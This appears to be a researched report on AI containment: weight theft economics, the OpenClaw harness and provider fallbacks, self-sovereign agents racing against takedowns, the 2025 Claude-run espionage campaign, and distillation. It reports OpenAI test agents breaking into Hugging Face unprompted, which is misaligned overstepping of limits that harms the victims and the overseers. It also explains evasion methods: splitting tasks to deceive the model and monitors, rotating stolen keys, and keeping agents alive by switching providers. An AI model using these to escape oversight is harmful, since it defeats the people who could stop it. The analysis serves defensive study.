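These numbers could easily be several times too high or too low. Epoch AI treats every request as new, ignoring the work that a server can reuse between an agent's calls, which probably makes the figures for long prompts too low. On the other hand, Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is considerably smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a larger stolen model would run fewer agents on the same chips.

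Small thieves also use their chips less efficiently because they serve fewer users at once. At each step the chips have to read the weights from memory, which takes as long for 100 users as for 870. In Epoch AI's calculation, before allowing for real-world losses, a rack serving 870 users at once produces about six times as much text as one serving 100.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. That is enough for 4.4 million agents at 50 tokens a second each. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, for inference. A thief with 1,000 H100s would have about 0.2% of that computing power.

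The least certain number is the 100 attempts, which now looks much too high for routine programming. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 642 repairs to real software projects, and Claude Opus 5 completed 99.4% of them with one attempt each. A thief would need many attempts only for work near the limit of the model's ability, though that may be the work that would motivate someone to steal it.

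### What the harness adds

A thief who has only the weights also needs a harness. If much of an agent's ability came from the developer's own harness, that would be a second reason to think the weights are less valuable. Researchers can test how much the harness contributes by running one model in different harnesses on the same benchmark.

Many published comparisons show large gaps between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several, including one of 15 percentage points for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Position* (2026), a paper on the flaws of coding benchmarks, compares harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and Vaughan (2026) reports the range in a blog post about the paper. Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard shows smaller gaps for more recent models.

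| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 79.8% (ForgeCode) | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.2% (Terminus 2) | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4% (Terminus 2) | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 2.7 |

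It is hard to tell how much of these gaps comes from the harness. Liu and Han (2026) note in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that ten runs of one unchanged agent can differ by up to 6 points, and that most earlier comparisons relied on a single run. They ran seven models in three harnesses on software repairs, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. They also blocked internet access, because in early tests with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published solution.

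Changing the harness altered the outcome of a median 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same as repeating the run with the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. None of the three harnesses was consistently best. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, is a free program that gives the model only one tool, the command line, and does not manage its memory. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 36 or 37 with Anthropic's own Claude Code.

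Liu and Han did find that the choice of harness mattered with particular models. OpenCode, another free harness, scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a long response was cut off. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Dan and colleagues got a similar result with three open-weight models. Changing the harness moved two models' scores by less than 2 points and the third's by 7.5. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares harnesses on AI research tasks. The harness hardly affected the best result from three attempts, but it affected the average result somewhat more. A few extra attempts can apparently make up for a worse harness.

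The harness has a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so a thief who used the second could complete about half as many tasks with the same chips. For one of Liu and Han's models, cost varied three- to fourfold between harnesses.

I would not stretch these results to every kind of agent.

The benchmarks are mostly separate programming tasks with a clear test of success, while a two-week project such as Carlini's compiler depends far more on how the agents keep and share notes. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. For ordinary coding work, though, a thief could download a good enough harness for free, leaving the weights and the chips as the scarce items.

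### Cheaper inference and smaller models

Ord's argument depends on inference staying expensive. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, falling costs would offset a hundredfold increase in inference spending in two to three years. Epoch AI adds that the trend may overstate what small models can do, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

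A thief would get only part of this saving. New chips and better software for running models make stolen weights cheaper to use, but much of the saving comes from newer models that need fewer tokens. To reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Somebody who had stolen o4-mini in April would still have needed about 43 million tokens in December. The same progress also improves the models that anyone can download, which shortens the time that stolen weights stay better than free ones.

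The most capable agents may be getting more expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart from the evaluation group METR to estimate what agents cost per hour of equivalent human work. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Ord warns that the OpenAI prices were estimates and that the chart covers few models. The method probably also overstates costs, since it divides the budget needed for the longest successful tasks by the length of a more typical one. Even at $350 an hour, 200 hours of work would cost $70,000, which would not deter a thief with one valuable target.

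Rising demand for tokens may matter more to thieves who rent their chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce tokens is growing 3.4-fold, and it expects the price of using large models to rise. A thief who already owns a data centre would be largely protected from that rise.

Smaller models are easier to steal. The Belgian research centre imec reports that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, fits on a single chip and outscores models several times its size. At one byte per weight, a secret model of that size would take 7.5 hours to copy over the one-megabyte-a-second connection in the earlier example, compared with 11.6 days for a model with a trillion weights. But small models are still much weaker on difficult work. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B solved between 14 and 20 of the 45 hardest tasks, while Claude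 Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38.

### Which thieves the argument fits

The argument applies to a thief who wants to sell access to the stolen model. The thief would have to pay for inference on every request and compete with the developer on price. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that even a state such as Russia could do this, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The argument also applies to a company that hopes to match a leading laboratory's use of agents. According to the investor Tunguz, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by August 2026. Giving 1,000 researchers the same amount would cost about $220 million a year.

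A criminal group with a single rack could not run millions of agents, but it could run a couple of thousand on ordinary tasks, or about 25 if each task needed 100 attempts. That may be plenty for extortion or fraud. The argument fails for a group that wants help with one weapon or one break-in, an exception Ord himself makes.

It is also weak for a state with large data centres. With 100,000 modern chips, such a state could run hundreds of thousands of agents, even with long prompts. It could spread them over several sites, since inference, unlike training, does not need one enormous data centre. The state would also skip the cost of training and might get a model that the developer had not released to anyone.

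Ord's calculation also leaves out the developer's permanent loss of control. After a theft, the weights are on the thief's machines, the agents' memory is in a harness the thief chose, and only the owner of the chips can stop the calls. The calls would end if the thief ran out of money, or if somebody seized or disconnected the chips. A state that owns its data centres faces little risk of either, so Ord's argument is a poor reason to relax the RAND levels aimed at states, though it may justify worrying less about thieves with commercial motives.

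## OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory outside the model

OpenClaw is a free, open-source harness that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Owners who connect it to a commercial model pay the provider for calls and never handle the weights, but they keep the rest of the agent on their own computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a side project to see what a model could do with a lasting memory, tools and access to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies were running by April 2026.

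### The process, the files and the schedule

An OpenClaw agent depends on a background process, the Gateway, which receives messages, runs the agent loop and passes on the model's tool requests. According to Claw Planet, an unofficial guide, each machine has one Gateway, which runs as a system service. OpenClaw runs the tools directly on the owner's computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox. ClawDocs' *Core concepts* describes how owners can also pair phones and other computers with the Gateway, which lets the agent use those devices' cameras, screens and command lines.

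The agent's character and memory are in a folder of text files, the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the main ones:

- SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries.
- AGENTS.md contains its operating instructions, including how to use its memory.
- USER.md describes the owner's preferences, relationships and current projects.
- MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and OpenClaw loads it only in private sessions with the owner.
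- A dated file for each day serves as a running log.

By default, OpenClaw puts at most 60,000 characters from these files into the prompt, plus 4,000 about the owner. At four characters per token, that is about 16,000 tokens. So most of what distinguishes one owner's assistant from another's at the start of a session fits in a short text.

The Gateway can also start the agent on a timer. OpenClaw used to call these wake-ups heartbeats and now treats them as ordinary scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Setup creates one job that normally has the agent check every 30 minutes for anything that needs attention. The job waits until the agent is idle, and the agent can finish the check without messaging the owner. The agent can edit the job's notes, which become part of the prompt at the next check. Without model calls, the timer would keep running but the agent would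 do nothing.

One setting determines which model OpenClaw uses, whether a company's or one on the owner's own machine. OpenClaw's *Models CLI* describes an optional list of fallbacks. If the usual model stops responding, OpenClaw first tries any other login it has for the same provider, then works down the list, and checks from time to time whether the original is back. An agent with two providers on its list can therefore keep running when one becomes unavailable, without any action by its owner.

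OpenClaw does not always fall back to another model. If the owner has picked a model for a particular session and that model is unreachable, OpenClaw reports an error instead of trying another. It also does not send another company's model a request that Claude has refused on safety grounds, according to *Anthropic*, OpenClaw's guide to using Claude. Since the code is open, a determined owner could presumably remove that restriction.

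### What carries over to a new model or computer

An owner can change the model mid-conversation with one command. The text files stay unchanged, and the new model receives the existing transcript. OpenClaw still recommends starting a new session, because the new model may have a smaller context window or handle tools differently. Recent Claude models also tie their saved reasoning to the model that produced it and to the text that came before, so OpenClaw leaves that reasoning out after a switch. Switching back usually does not restore it.

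The new model's only sign of the change is the text in its prompt. In Hermes, a similar agent from the AI company Nous Research, switching models rewrites the prompt line that names the current model, according to the company's *Configuring models*.

To move an agent to another computer, the owner copies the workspace, enters its new location in OpenClaw's settings and checks that the agent points to it. OpenClaw recommends backing up the workspace in a private online repository, so a copy may already be on another company's servers. Past conversations are in a separate database, which the owner can also copy. The same database file holds saved model logins, so somebody who stole it might get both the agent's history and a way to make more model calls. Copying an agent does not stop the original, so two agents can start from the same memory and then diverge.

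| Part of the agent | Where it is | After a change of model | After copying only the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character, instructions and long-term memory | Text files in the workspace | Unchanged | Present on both computers |
| Conversation history | Database outside the workspace | Still available, without some of the reasoning | Missing from the new computer |
| Notes for scheduled checks | Database outside the workspace | Unchanged | Missing from the new computer |
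| Model logins | Mostly outside the workspace | A new provider needs its own login | The new computer needs a login |
| Weights | The provider's servers, or the owner's machine for a local model | A different model's weights | Unchanged |

### Anthropic's restrictions and what users did

Many owners connected OpenClaw to Claude because subscribers paid a flat price. The Next Web reports that an OpenClaw agent running nonstop could use $1,000 to $5,000 of model calls in a day at Anthropic's normal rates, while a Max subscription cost $200 a month.

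Anthropic restricted this use in steps. Early in 2026 it changed a server setting, and OpenClaw and several similar tools stopped working, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). In February it revised its terms to limit subscription logins to its own products. On 4 April it stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. The company said such tools put "an outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of locking out open source. The April change mainly raised the price, since customers could still use OpenClaw with Claude if they paid for the calls separately.

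Anthropic later retreated. In May it announced a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses, which drew many angry replies, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). In June it paused that plan, and Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that third-party use draws on the ordinary subscription limits for now. The rules are still somewhat confusing, because Anthropic forbids outside developers from routing requests through users' subscription logins, but OpenClaw can pass a request to the owner's installed copy of Claude Code, which handles the login itself.

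One user's response shows how little an agent may depend on a particular provider. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* is a first-hand account by an analyst whose assistant, Kyoshi, gave diet advice, organised files and reviewed documents. After the April change, running Kyoshi on Claude would have cost $25 to $50 a day. The analyst looked into running a model at home, then switched Kyoshi to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, through OpenRouter, a service that forwards calls to many companies' models. The cost fell about twentyfold, to perhaps $1.25 to $2.50 a day. The analyst kept Claude for serious programming and does not report testing whether Kyoshi worked as well after the switch.

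Other users said they were moving to OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it. Angry replies on social media are weak evidence of how many people left.

Kyoshi used weights on Anthropic's servers before the switch and weights held by a company serving Kimi afterwards. Its memory stayed in OpenClaw's files. Anthropic could refuse its calls before the switch, and OpenRouter could refuse them afterwards, while the owner could shut down the Gateway at any time. Anthropic's decision affected a great many agents at once, which is real control over inference, but changing a setting was enough to keep this one running.

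### Moving a running program to another device

Some programs that agents build can run without further model calls. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes small programs meant to run for months beside cameras and sensors. A supervising program restarts any that crash, with their saved data intact.

The demonstration used a lamp, a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) and a laptop with a webcam. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one program that turned on the lamp when the camera detected a person, and another that counted the detections. The operator had deliberately asked for a counter that would divide by zero when it reached ten. The counter failed three times in four seconds, the model repaired the code, and the count continued. When the operator typed a command to move the counter to the Raspberry Pi, Wactorz stopped it, sent its code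 and saved data there, and restarted it from the same count.

The demonstration took less than four minutes and used $0.13 of model calls. That total includes writing and repairing the programs, not just the move, which mostly consisted of sending a small amount of data. Kasnesis and colleagues limit the saved state to 8 megabytes by default, with another 64 megabytes for larger items such as trained models.

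In Wactorz, devices such as the Raspberry Pi make no model calls, so only a conventional program moved, not the model that wrote it. If Anthropic had closed the account a minute later, the counter would have kept counting, but the model could not have repaired it again. The same would apply to a harmful program that an agent had left running, and somebody would still have to find and stop it.

This was one run of one scenario, and a person ordered the move. The repair also removed the division that the user had requested. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that their system repairs code so that it runs, and that the repaired code may not do what the user wanted.

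### Agents that would pay for themselves

OpenClaw's owners pay its bills and decide where it runs. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if an agent did both itself. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can "sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources" and can plan and act online without continuing human participation. Such an agent would work without real-time oversight, obtain and spend its own money, be able to move or copy itself between computers, and adapt its methods when conditions change.

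Their paper arranges the path to such an agent in four levels. An agent reaches the second when its expected income over some period at least equals its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

*R* is revenue, and the costs are for inference, outside tools, rented computers, payment fees and failed attempts. As evidence that agents can earn money, Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that can reportedly run for about a dollar an hour. Running that model continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for other costs. This is only a rough comparison because the two figures come from different systems, but it suggests that an agent with a low-paying job might barely cover its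 costs.

Qu and colleagues also cite a test in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. The test dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to what current agents could earn. In any case, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only at a narrow task or part of the time.

A few projects have tried parts of the idea. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete with one another. According to Qu and colleagues, most such agents depend on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, which makes them vulnerable to changes in a platform's rules.

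| Level | What the agent does | What would stop it | What people have shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools with accounts and computing that a person supplies | Ending the process or cancelling its credentials | Everyday use, including OpenClaw |
| 2 | Controls its own money and covers its costs | Shutting down its one host or account | Some earnings, with little evidence of lasting self-support |
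| 3 | Rents new computers and continues there without human help | Removing copies faster than it can replace them | Separate pieces and limited experiments |
| 4 | Also tests and installs changes to its own code and strategy | No single company or authority, if the design works | A projection from existing technologies |

Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility because wallets, cloud rental, paid work and automated software updates already exist, and somebody could combine them. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not show that the combination would be reliable. An agent that succeeds at each of 20 necessary steps 95% of the time completes all of them only 36% of the time, if the failures are independent and it cannot recover from any of them. Qu and colleagues list accumulating errors and harmful self-modifications among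 the main obstacles.

### Whether new copies can outrun takedowns

The condition for the third level is a race between two rates:

λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>

The first is the rate at which the agent brings new copies into operation, and the second is the rate at which others shut copies down. Suppose each copy starts two more a month on average and faces an average of one takedown a month. The expected number of copies then grows, but a small group could still die out through bad luck. In the standard model of this kind of process, the probability that *n* initial copies eventually all disappear is

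(λ<sub>takedown</sub> ÷ λ<sub>spawn</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 50% for one copy and about 0.1% for ten.

This calculation treats each takedown as a separate event, which is reasonable if different hosting companies find and remove copies one by one. But every copy also depends on calls to a model, and if all the copies use one provider account, closing that account stops them all at once. Suppose the provider has a 10% chance each week of finding and closing the account, and the agent cannot replace it. The agent's chance of lasting a year is then 0.9<sup>52</sup>, or about 0.4%, no matter how quickly it rents new computers.

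A shared payment account creates the same weakness. Qu and colleagues note that if copies use a common wallet, the developer could stop them by withdrawing the money. They expect developers to prefer shared wallets at first, because a shared wallet lets the developer collect the profits. The first agents of this kind may therefore be easier to stop than fully independent ones.

Qu and colleagues could reply that their condition counts only "viable" copies, and that a copy without a model is not viable. Closing the shared account would then count as a sudden, very large takedown. This makes the condition correct, but to tell whether an agent met it, people would need to know how many of the computers it occupied relied on the same supplier, as well as how many it occupied in total.

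A stronger reply is that the agent can switch providers, as OpenClaw already does when its owner has set up fallbacks. An agent with accounts at three providers, each with the same 10% weekly chance of closure, stops only if all three close in the same week, provided it always replaces a closed account before the next week. Its chance of lasting a year rises to (1 − 0.1<sup>3</sup>)<sup>52</sup>, or about 95%.

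That figure depends heavily on the closures being independent. Three models reached through one OpenRouter account would still have a single point of failure, and providers that shared information about abuse could close several accounts together. The agent would also have to open new accounts without help, but OpenClaw's fallbacks only choose among logins that somebody has already supplied.

Paying for model calls may be easier than these obstacles suggest. Qu and colleagues note that OpenRouter accepts cryptocurrency, which an agent can spend without a bank account. Some models are also free, and an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Models CLI* describes a command that searches OpenRouter for them, though using them still requires an OpenRouter key. An agent might therefore keep running after its money was gone, but cancelling the key would stop every copy that used it.

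If each copy of the agent runs an open-weight model on its own host, the agent doesn't need an outside model supplier. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, runs on a single chip and would take about four minutes to download at one gigabit per second. The agent would have to rent a suitable chip for every copy and earn enough to cover its costs with a model less capable than the best commercial ones. Researchers have tested whether agents can carry out the copying themselves.

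Guarding a company's secret weights would not affect such an agent. Each host would supply both the computer and the model calls, so the number of hosts would then be a fair measure of whether the agent could last. To stop it, the owners of those machines would have to find the copies and shut them down faster than the agent could rent new machines.

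## The 2025 spying campaign run through ordinary Claude accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group and called it the first known large cyberattack in which AI carried out most of the operation. The hackers created a network of accounts and made model calls through them, as ordinary customers do, so they did not need Claude's weights.

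### How the harness divided the work

The group built its own harness around Claude Code and connected it to common security-testing programs, most of them free. An operator entered a target, and the harness had Claude divide the operation into narrow technical jobs for subagents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the subagents were not told the wider purpose. The operators also posed as employees of security firms testing a client's defences.

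The harness tracked how far each intrusion had got and combined the results of many sessions. Claude recorded what it had found and taken in plain text files, so that work could resume after an interruption or pass from one operator to another. Carlini's compiler project was designed similarly, so no session needed to hold the whole job. Dividing the work also helped the hackers hide its purpose from the model.

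### What Claude did and what people decided

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to keep. In its shorter summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result. If each target needed six decisions of 20 minutes each, one person working nine-hour days could handle 30 targets in about seven working days. This roughly fits an estimate by Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Graham told Congress that Claude had let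 one operator do the work of a ten-person team (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

The calculation probably overstates Claude's contribution, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, and the operators had to check its claims. The 80–90% figure also covers only the tactical work, not building the harness. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said building the harness was the hardest part and took the most human work.

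The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

### What closing the accounts achieved

The weights stayed under Anthropic's control throughout, while the agents' memory was stored in the attackers' harness and files. The attackers could stop the model calls by switching off the harness. Anthropic could also stop them by closing the accounts, and when it did, Claude's part in the operation ended.

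The bans came late, however. Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. An automated alarm led to a human investigation. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the operation's extent and banning accounts as it found them, so some accounts may have worked for more than three weeks. In Anthropic's two examples, Claude needed three to ten hours in total to get into a network and to extract and sort a database.

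Seth Magaziner, a member of Congress, asked Graham why detection had taken so long. Graham replied that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model. Magaziner suggested that any request to look for weaknesses in a system should raise an immediate flag, but security teams make such requests every day for good reasons.

Closing the group's Claude accounts could not recover stolen data, cancel stolen passwords, or remove the hidden accounts Claude had created on victims' systems. Anthropic found evidence that the group had already handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Those teams could continue without Claude, and only the victims could shut them out. Anthropic's warnings to the victims were therefore at least as important as the bans. The group also kept its harness and notes, and could presumably have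 adapted them to another model.

Guarding the weights mattered here indirectly. If the attackers had run a copy of Claude on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no requests to inspect and no accounts to close. Michael Coates, a security investor and former Twitter security chief, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that American companies can put safeguards on their own models but will lose that control as Chinese models reach the same level.

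### Why a single call reveals so little

A model can judge a request only by the text that comes with it. A request to check whether a password works could come from an administrator, a hired tester or a thief. The provider can examine many calls together, but only if it knows which ones are related.

Suppose that one in 1,000 customers doing security work is an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest customer to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that the customer is an attacker from 0.1% to about 0.2%. If one customer makes ten different requests of this sort, and each is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of

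2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024,

and the customer is about as likely as not to be an attacker. If the attacker makes each request from a different account, every account stays at 0.2%, and the provider has no good reason to ban any of them.

The 2025 group used many accounts, each with its own instances of Claude working on parts of the attacks. Anthropic had to connect the accounts before it could combine the evidence, and the group had routed its traffic through a private network to make the accounts difficult to connect.

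Experiments confirm that splitting a task helps attackers. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, each divided into parts. The average success rate was 18.7% when a single prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one at a time in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. Two of the models were hardly more vulnerable when the tasks were split. The paper also presents a detector that lists what each user has obtained across sessions and flags the user when the list covers enough of a known harmful project. The detector assumes that an attacker uses one user ID, so it would not by itself have caught a group that used many.

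Monitors can also raise the alarm too late to be much help against data theft. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, most of which a model had partly simulated. Given one harmful run and one harmless run, monitors that judged the agent's actions would rank the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time, even when the attacker had split up the task. But on split tasks, all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm in the useful period between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal.

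Detecting attacks is harder in practice than in the tests by Pramod and colleagues. They allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless runs. At that rate, a provider with a million harmless runs a day would have up to 100,000 false alarms to review. Each of their transcripts also contained the whole attack, whereas Anthropic had to piece the 2025 campaign together from many accounts.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

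Several security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the disclosure "a marketing stunt". Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that security products could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had stepped in.

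Anthropic conceded part of this. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic", and Graham testified that it had used no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic also corrected its summary a day after publication. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but at the operation's peak Claude made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

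These doubts matter little to containment, because the weights, the harness and the accounts would have been in the same places even if Claude had done only half the work.

Beaumont's other, more relevant complaint is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can use to recognise the same intruder. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these indicators, defenders cannot tell whether this group attacked them too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. That leaves out most possible victims, and only they could remove whatever the intruders left behind.

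The attribution to China also rests mainly on Anthropic's evidence. Graham cited the network the attackers used, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched China's, including lunch breaks and national holidays. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. Graham favours a simpler explanation, that Claude was particularly good at this kind of work.

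### Attackers who use somebody else's account

Account closure looked like a weaker defense a year later. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the 2025 group's way of working. Free attack harnesses now provide much of what that group had to build itself.

Some of these attackers steal API keys, the credentials programs use to make model calls, from Anthropic's customers instead of opening accounts. One French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so the requests blended in with the owners' own. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Affiliates of a criminal group called ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Another criminal stole an AI company's keys for several providers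 and immediately began using them for further attacks.

When Anthropic cancels a stolen key, it interrupts a paying customer's service, and the attacker can switch to another key. An attacker who used 20 keys one after another, for three weeks each, could keep going for more than a year, as long as the unused keys stayed valid. Customers who store keys carelessly therefore weaken the provider's control of inference.

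Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users differed from the rest more in how well they orchestrated the model's work than in their technical skill. That ability is in the harness and the people who run it, so banning an account does not remove it.

### Training a rival model on Claude's answers

A rival company can also use accounts to train its own model on Claude's answers, which gives it something more lasting than help with one attack. This is distillation, one of the routes on RAND's list. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to distill Claude without permission.

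In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply. The figures in its September report were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
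| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

Claude's weights never leave Anthropic during distillation, and the model trained on Claude's answers can have a different size and design. It gains some of the ability visible in those answers, especially in programming, using tools and step-by-step reasoning, but it does not gain Claude's safeguards. Anthropic found in experiments that a distilled model may also gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects.

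If Alibaba's 151 million replies averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 151 billion tokens, or about 600 gigabytes of text. That is more than half the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples, and the text left through the interface that every customer uses. But 151 billion tokens is only 1.5% of the 10 trillion that Ord assumes for training a GPT-4-level model, so the replies could improve a model Alibaba had already trained but could not replace that training.

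Each account in a campaign can look ordinary. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 a day per account, or 36 an hour, which one busy coding agent could easily produce. In the February cases, Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

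When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the collection quickly moved to a second pool. Many of these companies buy access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the collectors' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training.

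Stronger safeguards on a single model can work. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities and gave up. But it then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's figures show how much these companies collected, but they don't measure how much the companies' models improved as a result. Anthropic also has a stake in how large that improvement was. It supports restrictions on chip sales to China, and argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show the restrictions have failed, because that progress depends in significant part on copying American models.

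Some of the companies also passed customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi models, and showed them Claude's replies. Someone who had moved an agent from Claude to Kimi could therefore still have been using Claude, and banning Moonshot's accounts could have affected an agent whose owner didn't know it was using Claude.

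Anthropic can refuse new requests, but it cannot remove Claude's earlier answers from another company's training data. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the answers it collected to train several versions of Qwen. Alibaba and Moonshot have both released models whose weights anyone can download. If Claude's answers improved any of those models, people can use some of the ability Anthropic was guarding without an account with any company.

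## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it, whereas people chose the targets of the 2025 spying campaign. OpenAI controlled the weights, the chips and the test environment, so it could have stopped the model calls at any time. But it didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

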